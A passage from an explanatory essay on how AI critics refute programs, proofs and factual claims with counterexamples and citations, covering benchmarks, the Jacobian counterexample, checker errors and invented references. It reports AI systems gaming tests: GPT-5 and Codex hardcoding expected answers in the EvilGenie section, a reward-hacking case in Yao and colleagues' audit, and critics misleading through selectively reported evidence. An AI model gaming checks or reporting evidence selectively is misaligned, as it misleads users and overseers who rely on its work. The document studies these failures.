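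On the harder USACO-Judge problems, Qwen without tools rejected about 85% of the faulty programs and 75% of the correct ones. By the formula from the worked example, its rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.85/0.75, or about 1.1. A reader who initially saw a two-thirds chance of a fault would raise that to only 69%. The same model found a valid counterexample for 21.7% of the faulty programs, and each one is as strong evidence of a fault as a valid counterexample from GPT-5.5.

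Most of the model's unsuccessful attempts were harmless because the checker could reject them automatically. On the Easy set, over 90% of the inputs its scripts printed were legal, but the faulty program handled more than three quarters of those correctly.

The strongest models have a much smaller gap between how often they call a program faulty and how often they find an input that breaks it. GPT-5.5 called 89.9% of the programs in the Hard set faulty and broke 77.0%, so it probably judged about one in eight programs in the set correctly without finding a working input.

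### Bugs in larger projects

A contest program usually fits in one file and reads one input, but exposing a bug in a large project may require creating several objects, calling functions in the right order and adding a test that fails when the result is wrong.

In September 2026, *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues) measured this with 1,300 bugs that an AI system had inserted into six real Java projects. Each bug was in code that one of the project's existing tests already ran, and the researchers kept it only if that test then failed. They removed the contents of the test and gave the project to another AI system, along with the bug's type and location. That system had three attempts to write a test that exposed the bug.

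Some of the bugs involve a Java rule that equal objects must have equal hash codes, the numbers that hash tables use to decide where to store things. If a class breaks this rule, a program can put an object in a hash set, look up an equal one and fail to find it. Spotting the fault may be quick, but a test that exposes it has to build two equal objects, store one and search for the other.

The best of the six systems, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, produced a working test for 68.9% of a random sample of 900 bugs, averaged over two versions of the task. In one version it also received a list of the functions that the original test had run, which raised its success rate from 67.1% to 70.7%. The weakest system succeeded on 18.2%.

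Codex succeeded much less often when there was more surrounding code. When the bug was a reversed condition, even with the list of functions, it succeeded in 80% of cases where the original test ran few functions and 52% of cases where the test ran the most.

These systems started with a correct report of each bug's location and type, so Qi and colleagues measured only the step from a located error to a witness. Even then, the best system failed for nearly a third of real bugs. A missing test is therefore some evidence against a report, but doesn't refute it. Suppose half of a critic's reports are real, and a system with this success rate tries to confirm them and never produces a valid-looking test for a false one. Of 100 reports, it confirms about 34. The remaining 66 include about 16 real bugs, or 24%. A maintainer who discarded all 66 would avoid examining 50 false reports but lose nearly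 a third of the real bugs.

The assumption about false reports is generous. Every bug in WitnessGym was real, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would write a misleading test for a bug that doesn't exist.

### Training models to disprove mathematical claims

In mathematics, a critic usually has to find a counterexample and prove that it works. Li and colleagues trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to write the Lean proofs.

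Few collections of false statements exist for such training, so Li and colleagues made their own from true ones. They started with a theorem that has at least two conditions,

H₁(x) and H₂(x) ⇒ C(x), for every x,

and dropped one of them, say H₁. If the theorem needed that condition, the shorter claim is false, and the model has to find an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

For example, if a < b and c > 0, then ac < bc. Without the condition c > 0, the claim fails for a = 1, b = 2 and c = -1, because -1 is not less than -2. Any counterexample to the claim without the condition must violate that condition, since otherwise the original theorem would apply. Li and colleagues therefore gave a model partial credit for proving that its example violated the dropped condition, even if it couldn't finish the rest. This gave the model more to learn from on difficult problems.

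This method turned about 322,000 theorems into 575,000 problems. Some have no solution, because a theorem may still hold without a condition that one proof of it used. The models were trained only on attempts whose proofs Lean accepted, so unsolvable problems wasted computation but didn't teach the models anything false.

Li and colleagues then tested the pair on 1,058 problems based on four textbooks of counterexamples. It solved 222 in one try and 302 in nine tries. The best of the other systems, DeepSeek-Prover-v2, solved 127 in one try, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 solved 61. Some of the problems contain translation errors, so a perfect score may be impossible. The trained pair was also tested on about 3,000 statements drawn from the steps of AI-written proof attempts, and it disproved 213 of them in one try. This task is closer to what a critic of proofs has to do.

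These success rates, 21% in one try on the textbook problems, are far below those for contest programs. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the comparison systems were from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what the largest models could do in late 2026. An attempt could also fail because the model found a valid counterexample but couldn't write the Lean proof. Sometimes the proof-writing model ignored the proposed counterexample and used another. Lean would accept such a proof, and the claim would be false, but the proposed counterexample might not work.

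### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much harder to find than anything in those textbooks, but easy to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The map takes three numbers x, y and z to three others:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
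- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker has to confirm that the map has no inverse and that its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, as the conjecture requires. The determinant, calculated from the map's nine partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point.

The missing inverse takes a few lines of arithmetic. At (0, 0, -1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, and the result is (-1/4, 0, 0). At (1, -3/2, 13/2), xy is -3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal -1/2, and the three components are

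- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of x and y leaves the first component unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, so (-1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (-1/4, 0, 0). Three different points therefore map to (-1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

Checking the determinant condition takes more algebra. Near the origin the map behaves like (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is -2, but the determinant has to be -2 everywhere. A computer algebra system can expand it and confirm that all the other terms cancel, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for verifying the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their work is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and they note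 that Lean checks appeared the same day.

In the 2026 blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly, but that its formula at first looks like a "massive miracle". For a general map of this degree, well over a thousand terms would have to cancel, with far fewer coefficients to adjust, so brute force was very unlikely to find the example.

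Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao reworks, though nobody needed it to know that the conjecture was false. The explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to give the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, which is why three points land in the same place.

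The example also disproves the conjecture in more than three dimensions, since you can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

### When the counterexample needs a long proof

Two months earlier, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved another famous conjecture, and that counterexample was much harder to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Suitably scaled square grids were the best arrangements known, and he conjectured that nothing could do much better. More precisely, the number of such pairs should be at most

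n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, although very slowly.

No single arrangement of points can refute this conjecture, because a large enough C allows for any number of unit distances it has. A disproof needs infinitely many arrangements and a proof that together they rule out every C. Claims about programs can have the same form. One slow run shows that a program exceeds a two-second limit, but it can't show that the running time grows faster than linearly with input size.

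According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. The original paper doesn't give a value for ε, which would be very small.

A reader has to follow the proof to confirm this. The arrangements come from infinite class field towers, an advanced construction in number theory, and counting the unit distances depends on that theory. According to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026), OpenAI gave outside mathematicians access to the argument before the announcement so that they could check it. Nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, then published a shorter version, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

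Checking the proof by computer was also a much larger job than checking the Jacobian map. The system described in *Beyond the Library* (2026) produced a 14,831-line Lean version, and another system's version had about 33,000 lines. Both versions assume two earlier theorems without proving them. For the shorter version, people compared the statements of those theorems with the published sources by hand.

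The disproof is a counterexample in the ordinary mathematical sense, but at first it had little of what makes a witness useful, because checking it meant judging a whole proof, which both models and people find difficult. If a critic returned an argument like this against someone's conjecture, a reader who didn't know the necessary number theory would still have to trust the critic or find an expert.

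Checking can become easier later, though. Alpöge found a one-page disproof of the conjecture in the form given above, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* provides a complete Lean check that assumes no earlier theorem. His result beats every constant C, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but it is weaker than OpenAI's because it does not achieve a fixed power n^(1+ε).

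## How can a valid counterexample still mislead?

A successful check shows only that the work fails in this one case under the checker's rules. Readers usually care about a broader question, such as whether the program needs fixing, whether a conjecture is false, or which of two programs is better. A counterexample that passed its check can still lead them to the wrong answer.

### When the checker is wrong

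A programming contest's judging system uses a validator to confirm that an input is legal and a checker to judge the program's output. Both tools are programs, so they can contain mistakes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for inputs that break contest programs. The agent first searches for inputs and outputs that the validator or checker classifies wrongly, and repairs the tool whenever it finds one.

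| Mistake | Effect on a critic's counterexamples |
|---|---|
| The validator accepts an illegal input | A bogus counterexample can pass |
| The validator rejects a legal input | A real counterexample fails the check |
| The output checker accepts a wrong answer | A real counterexample fails the check |
| The output checker rejects a correct answer | A bogus counterexample can pass |

Shi and colleagues used their repaired validators to check the test inputs in CodeContests, a 2022 collection of contest problems, and found that only 71.4% were legal. Programs don't have to handle illegal inputs, so failing on one isn't evidence that a program is faulty. In a newer version of the collection, 99.7% of the inputs were legal. Removing the illegal ones from that version lowered the share of faulty programs its tests detected from 82.18% to 82.08% on problems that need custom output checkers. Some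 faulty programs had therefore been correctly rejected only because they failed on illegal inputs.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found similar mistakes in LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems. Of the 154 hard problems they used, nine had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. One problem requires positive integers, but the expected answer in one test is "3 0" for the input 27, so a program that follows the problem statement fails. GPT-5 added special code to produce the wrong answers that the tests required, so trusting a bad test can make a program worse. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote test answers directly into its program on four of the nine faulty problems, but on only one of the other 145.

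A flawed reference solution can also cause an audit to discard valid counterexamples. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 agent-written programs that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. For each program, they looked for a new test that checked a requirement of the task, passed on the reference solution and failed on the agent's program. They found such a test for 1,545 programs (34.4%). But if the reference solution lacks a required behaviour, a legitimate test for that behaviour fails on it, and the audit discards the test.

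### When the specification is wrong

A Putnam competition problem concerns a function f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, where every coefficient is 0 or 1. The task is to show that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. Someone translated the conclusion into Lean as `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Infinitely many coefficients must be 1, because a finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator and can't equal 3/2. The sum for f(1) diverges, and Lean assigns 0 to a divergent sum. So f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational, and the formal statement is false.

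In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) report this disproof and 21 others, all checked by Lean. Their system, which normally writes proofs, produced them while working on standard benchmarks. Sixteen of the 22 false statements came from translation mistakes. Three more were faithful translations of false claims, one repeated a gap in a published paper, and two concerned deliberately faulty programs. A reader who took all 22 as mathematical refutations would have been wrong about most of them.

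A machine-checked disproof of a newly translated statement should therefore first raise suspicion about the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, which automated provers regularly try to prove and disprove. When people inspect the results, they mainly find misstated problems, and the maintainers have fixed 291 so far. There is less reason for suspicion when a statement has had years of scrutiny, or at least predates the counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture was already in the collection when its counterexample appeared, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit the counterexample.

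Misstated theorems can also be too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a theorem whose conditions nothing could satisfy, so a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradiction. Something similar happened with Erdős problem 124, which Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved in November 2025. When Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the proof was a big deal in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the formal statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős himself had left out a key condition, without which the problem follows from a known result.

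A misleading specification can cause someone to change code that was arguably right. In one of Maestro's tasks, two models each wrote the textbook version of a network-flow algorithm, and it passed every test. Maestro then found a network on which the code violated the specification, and sent the code back for repair. But the specification handled duplicate links differently from the textbook definition. Li and colleagues present the case as a bug that the tests missed, but it could equally be a mistake in the specification. Maestro cannot detect such mistakes because it treats the specification as fixed.

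Often the specification doesn't define the behavior being tested. One task in the audit by Yao and colleagues required a flag showing whether a log display was following its newest entries. The instructions didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution set it to false, and all 30 programs that had passed the official tests set it to true. A test for this case passed on the reference and failed on all 30, although both readings make sense.

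Yao and colleagues blame the instructions, rather than the program, when a program fails a requirement that no clause states and more than half of the models ignore. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had incomplete instructions. They acknowledge that the rule may excuse some real faults, because models can share a misreading or skip a clear requirement that no test rewards. Another version of the audit saved work by reusing each new test on every program for the same task, but only 49% of its refutations matched those of the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to incomplete instructions.

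### When the fault hardly matters

Maestro exposed a real but easily fixed gap in a published paper on hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The paper claims that certain hypergraphs with enough links always contain k links packed into a small number of points, but it never requires them to have at least k links. The Fano plane satisfies every condition for k = 8 but has only seven links, so the claim is false as written. Adding "with at least k links" fixes it and leaves the theorem almost as useful.

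Whether a fault matters can also depend on who chooses the inputs. Some programs compare long strings by converting each to a number, called a hash, and comparing the hashes. If two different strings have the same hash, the program treats them as equal. With a billion possible hashes, this happens to about one in a billion pairs of unrelated strings. Someone who wants such a pair can find one much faster by hashing many random strings, because 37,000 strings form nearly 700 million pairs, which gives about an even chance that two of them share a hash.

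Shi and colleagues' agent uses this method, along with a more direct one for common types of hash, and it broke every program it attacked this way. Such an input matters in a contest where rivals can submit it, or on a website open to attackers, but hardly matters for a program that compares a company's own file names. The counterexample is equally valid in all these settings because it proves only that a failing input exists, not how often one will occur.

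### When the explanation is wrong

A critic might pair the valid input [-3, -1] with the false explanation that `largest` skips the last element. The explanation looks plausible because the correct answer, -1, is the last element. A programmer who believes it will rewrite a loop that works and leave the wrong starting value in place, so the function will still return 0.

A second input can test the critic's explanation. If the loop skipped the last element, `largest` would return 3 for [3, 5], but it returns 5. If a critic also predicts results on other inputs, the reader can check its diagnosis separately from its counterexample. This check is useful because in one audit, 10.3% of wrong or empty diagnoses came with a working counterexample.

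Explanations about motives are harder to test. Yao and colleagues examined a program for moving readers' notes from one book record to another. It was supposed to count the notes it couldn't move because of a conflict, but it reported one failure however many conflicts there were. The official test had exactly one conflict, so the program passed. New tests with more notes showed that the program was wrong. Yao and colleagues classify the case as reward hacking, meaning that a model satisfies the test instead of doing the task. But they add that always reporting one failure doesn't by itself prove deliberate gaming, since the instructions described an example with "one failure" and could have been misunderstood.

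### When the critic chooses what to show

A critic can mislead with true evidence. Shi and colleagues compared models on a set of programming problems before and after adding counterexamples that their agent had found. With the original tests, Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 78.6% of the problems and GPT-5-Mini solved 78.4%. With the counterexamples, the scores fell to 76.5% and 76.7%.

A critic that favoured GPT-5-Mini could report only the counterexamples to Gemini's programs. The scores would then be 76.5% for Gemini and 78.4% for GPT-5-Mini, a lead of 1.9 points. A critic that favoured Gemini could give it a lead of the same size, 78.6% to 76.7%, by reporting only the counterexamples to GPT-5-Mini's programs. Every counterexample in either report would be valid, but when both models are tested their scores differ by only 0.2 points, which is too little to rank them.

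A valid counterexample can be weak evidence about which of two programs is worse if the critic attacked only one of them. Suppose a determined critic can find a fault in 95% of the worse programs in such comparisons and in 90% of the better ones. If it attacks only program A and produces a valid counterexample, A is certainly faulty. But by the formula from the worked example, the odds that A is the worse program rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A reader who started at 50% should move to 51%.

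Selective searching can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Yao and colleagues audited only programs that had passed the official tests, so their corrections could only lower the success rate, which fell from 50.6% to 33.2% of all 8,862 programs. They did not look for correct programs among the 4,375 that had failed. If 5% of those were correct but had been rejected by unfair tests, the corrected rate would be about 2.5 points higher. To compare two candidates fairly, a critic has to search both equally hard and report how much it searched, or each candidate needs its own critic.

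### Lakatos on counterexamples

After a valid counterexample, someone still has to decide what to change. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how mathematicians have made this decision. The book is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom about Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

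One response is to exclude the troublesome case by stating the formula for all polyhedra except those with cavities. This is reasonable when the case is degenerate and nobody meant to include it. For example, another of Maestro's disproofs concerned the claim that an irreducible polynomial with integer coefficients has, on average, one root modulo a prime. The Lean statement allowed the constant polynomial 2, which counts as irreducible but has no roots on average, so the repair is to exclude constants. However, a list of exceptions may be incomplete.

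A more cautious response is to restrict the claim to a safer class, such as convex polyhedra. Euler's formula holds for all of them, but the restriction also excludes other solids that obey the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. The classic proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the counterexample, a cube with a cavity, but works for the L-shaped block. The new condition excludes the counterexample for a reason that helps explain why the formula holds where it does.

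Mathematicians can also change a definition. If a polyhedron is a single connected surface instead of a solid, the cube with a cavity is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each obeys the formula. Lakatos called this defence "monster-barring" and distrusted it, because someone who can redefine a term after every counterexample never has to admit a mistake. But sometimes the old definition was wrong. Another Putnam problem asks for a proof that five points on a circle of radius 1 have the largest total distance between them exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version defined a regular pentagon as five points that someone can visit in a round trip of equal steps. An equilateral triangle with two of its corners counted twice fits that definition, but its total distance is 8√3, or about 13.9, compared with 15.4 for a true pentagon. Requiring the five points to be distinct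 makes the definition match the usual meaning of "regular pentagon".

Erdős problem 978 improved in this way. It originally asked whether certain polynomials f have infinitely many values f(n) that no prime's (k − 2)-th power divides. Repeated attempts to formalise it led to three added conditions, according to *Formal Conjectures*. One is that no prime's (k − 2)-th power divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer would trivially be no.

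These responses are legitimate for programs too. If the list holds exam scores, the program's author can fairly exclude [-3, -1] by adding "from 0 to 100" to the specification. The same edit is an evasion if users do enter negative numbers. A useful test is whether the people who rely on the work would have accepted the new wording before they saw the counterexample.

### Can these failures be repaired?

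A defender of counterexamples can reply that most of these failures can be inspected, and that one repair often fixes them for good. Shi and colleagues needed human experts to repair validators and output checkers in fewer than 5% of cases, and only once per problem. Li and colleagues suggest a simple fix for each of the 22 false statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports a theorem that could not be proved until its editors restored a missing pair of brackets. If a critic had said only that the Putnam statement was false, readers would have had no particular reason to check the brackets around 1/2.

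This reply has several weaknesses. A faulty validator can mislead every reader who relies on it until somebody notices the mistake. Repairs also don't reach every version automatically. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of the miniF2F benchmark, and researchers often don't report which one they used. When the specification is ambiguous, inspection may reveal the ambiguity without settling what the author wanted.

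A reader can also check a verdict to some extent, by asking the critic for its reasons or measuring how often its past verdicts were right.

Selective evidence is the hardest case for the reply. A reader who inspects the counterexamples to Gemini's programs can confirm that they are genuine, but can't tell from them that the critic didn't test GPT-5-Mini's programs. The reader has to examine how the critic searched, or independently look for faults in GPT-5-Mini's programs. An honest critic's overall verdict could even be the better guide here, since it can reflect faults in both models' programs that a one-sided list omits.

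## Can a cited source be trusted like a counterexample?

A critic that disputes a factual claim usually has no test to run, so it cites a source. It chooses which source and passage to show, so its quotations can be selective in the same way as one-sided counterexamples.

A citation has to pass four checks before it refutes a claim:

1. The source exists.
2. The source contains the quoted words.
3. In context, those words contradict the claim.
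4. The source is reliable on this point and representative of what other good sources report.

A program can do the first two by looking up the source and searching its text. The third requires someone to read and understand the passage, and the fourth may require knowledge of the subject or a search for other sources.

In the earlier example, an answer said that a bridge opened in 1931. Suppose a critic replies that this is wrong and quotes the city engineer's report for 1932, "The bridge opened to traffic on 4 May." A program finds the report in the city archive and the sentence in the report, so the citation passes the first two checks. But according to the preceding sentence in the report, flood damage had closed the bridge since December. The quotation describes a reopening, which is consistent with a first opening in 1931, so the critic has used a genuine quotation to reject a correct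 answer.

Now suppose there was no flood and the report does mean the first opening. The quotation then contradicts the answer, but the report could still be wrong, and several newspapers from 1931 may describe the opening ceremony. Reading the report more carefully would not reveal the error.

The checker sees the failure directly when `largest` returns 0 for [-3, -1]. But if a critic quotes a report about a bridge, the checker sees only the report, and any conclusion about the bridge also depends on the passage being true and meaning what the critic thinks it means.

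Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that 30% of claims are false and that the critic finds a genuine, contradicting passage for 60% of those. Against correct claims, it produces an invented quotation 10% of the time and a genuine but misleading one another 10%. If nobody checks the quotations, a claim with a quotation against it has a 56% chance of being false. Exact matching removes the invented quotations and raises this to 72%. If a reader also opens each source and recognises three quarters of the misleading passages, the chance rises to 91%. These figures assume that the checks never reject a valid quotation.

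### Tools that verify quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that guaranteed its quotations. It answered questions using pages from Google Search and attached a passage from one of them to each answer. While the model wrote a quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the page. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

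In GopherCite's evaluation, human raters did the third check. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers from the best versions met both conditions on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.

The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and gave an exact quotation from a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and gave an exact quotation from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

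Menick and colleagues point out that hardly any page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, so a true answer has little to quote. A critic trying to refute the claim that it can would have the same difficulty. They also note that no short quotation can establish that no US president was ever an AI researcher, because the evidence would have to cover every president, but a critic disputing that claim would need only one president's biography. Like counterexamples, quotations therefore work best against claims that something never happens.

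The fourth check was also unresolved, because GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned without checking their reliability. Menick and colleagues warn that a cited study can sound convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest adding an opponent who looks for quotations supporting the other side.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested such an opponent in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their models argued for answers to questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. In a debate, two models defended different answers, while in a consultancy a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.

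Both kinds of model could quote the story. A program checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

The label guaranteed only that the words appeared in the story in that order, not that they were relevant or that the debater had quoted enough of the passage. The program would have verified "he was dead" if the story contained "She wrongly believed he was dead". Because it ignored punctuation, it would also have verified those words if a character had only asked, "He was dead?"

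### Do quotations help the side that is right?

Quotations could make a critic more persuasive without making its refutations more accurate. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both the debaters and the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The same order held for consultancies. Without quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could lie about the story more easily.

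This setting favoured quotations. The researchers used only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly, so the story always determined the answer. The questions were also about the story itself, so nobody had to judge whether it was reliable. In many factual disputes the sources disagree, and a quotation from one of them is much weaker evidence.

The benefit also depended on having an opponent. Human judges reached the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one a judge-like model rated highest. Model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, even though the consultants' quotations went through the same program.

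The human judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 74% of the wrong consultancy decisions, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided passages that would have proved them wrong. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant offered none, it was hard to tell whether any existed. In debates, the most common problem was that the side with the right answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the wrong decisions.

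A critic that works alone is more like a consultant than a debater. Requiring it to quote its sources makes it harder for it to misstate what they contain, which should make its refutations more accurate. But quoting does little to stop the critic from leaving out relevant context, such as the next paragraph. The evidence is indirect because the models studied were defending answers to reading questions rather than checking someone else's facts.

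### How often do cited sources not exist?

Models without web access used to invent a large share of their sources. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models 1,200 medical questions and requested sources. Only 40% to 70% of the links from the models without web access led to a valid page. GPT-4 with Bing search did not have this problem.

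However, some systems with search still invent links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, most of which had search. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. Some of these may have been genuine links to pages that went offline before the archive saved them.

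Together, the two agents that wrote long research reports invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models that ran simpler searches. But Google's agent accounted for most of the gap. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

An ordinary program can catch most dead links. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of Python and let three models use it to correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

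Invented references are becoming more common in published papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a work that didn't exist. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 had a rate of one in 277. According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample and put the detection system's precision at 91%, but the design couldn't show how many invented references the system had missed.

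Computational linguistics has a higher rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three leading conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, and finds invented references in about 300 of them, or 1.7%. A program flagged references it couldn't match to a known title, and people then searched for each one by hand.

Courts have seen a similar rise. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve AI-fabricated material. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By November 2026 it held more than 2,000, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

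These counts can rise even as models become more reliable, because many more people now use the models and some still ask for references without turning on search. The court figures also include only cases that somebody noticed.

### How often do real sources fail to support the claim?

Web search helped much less with the third check. Wu and colleagues split each medical answer into separate statements and had GPT-4 compare every statement with every source in the answer. For GPT-4 with search, none of the sources supported about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The test was lenient, because a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even if the footnote beside it cited a different source. In the published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025),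 about 30% of statements from the newer GPT-4o with search were also unsupported.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) separates the two problems more clearly. It gave AI agents open questions in biomedicine and access to ten research databases, then examined the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only 0.7% of the citations pointed to nothing, but a model judge found that 15.9% of those that led to a real paper did not support the claim. If these rates apply to the whole set, there were about 34 invented citations and 768 unsupportive ones, so checking only for existence would have caught about 4% of the faulty citations.

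Fields differ a good deal. Jeong contrasts these results with a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of the references were fabricated.

In one of the biomedical answers, an agent stated that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited a real article about eyes that contains nothing about vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the correct trial in its text. A critic who pointed out the bad citation would be correct, but the error doesn't make the claim about the vaccine false, just as a faulty step in a proof doesn't make the theorem false.

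Lawyers, too, can automate only part of checking a citation. Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers a tool that matches legal citations against more than 18 million in its database. Hicks explains that the tool can show whether a case exists, but only a careful reading can show whether it supports the argument. Legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

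An exact-match check can also encourage the wrong repair. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing contained invented quotations. He corrected it by deleting the quotation marks and keeping the same inaccurate description of the cases. Because the cases were real, a search for sources or quotations would flag nothing in the corrected filing. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

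### When the mechanical check is wrong

Programs that look up sources make mistakes too. In January 2026, İlter audited 50 survey papers about language models and reported that 17.0% of their references could not be traced to any document. A corrected version published in November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The original program read the references from PDF files and often attached stray text to the end of an identifier, so valid identifiers failed to resolve. İlter traced 731 of the flagged references back to the papers' source files and found that none was invented. A critic that relied on this program would have raised hundreds of false alarms, each supported by a failed look-up that seemed to be objective evidence.

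The program had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, and nine of the 13 references that were actually invented were in those papers. Most of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One cited an existing paper on the Self-Refine method with its correct identifier, but gave it invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier leads to a real paper, which seems to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine mixed references, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

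These programs are short enough for someone to inspect and correct, as was the LEDA checker that never tested whether the selected links were in the network. İlter's new version never treats a failed look-up as evidence that a work doesn't exist. That rule matters for web links too. Rao and colleagues' program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links in the corrected answers, and when they opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only automated visitors. A critic's citation that a program can't reach should therefore count as unresolved, not refuted.

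### Can a second model check the citations?

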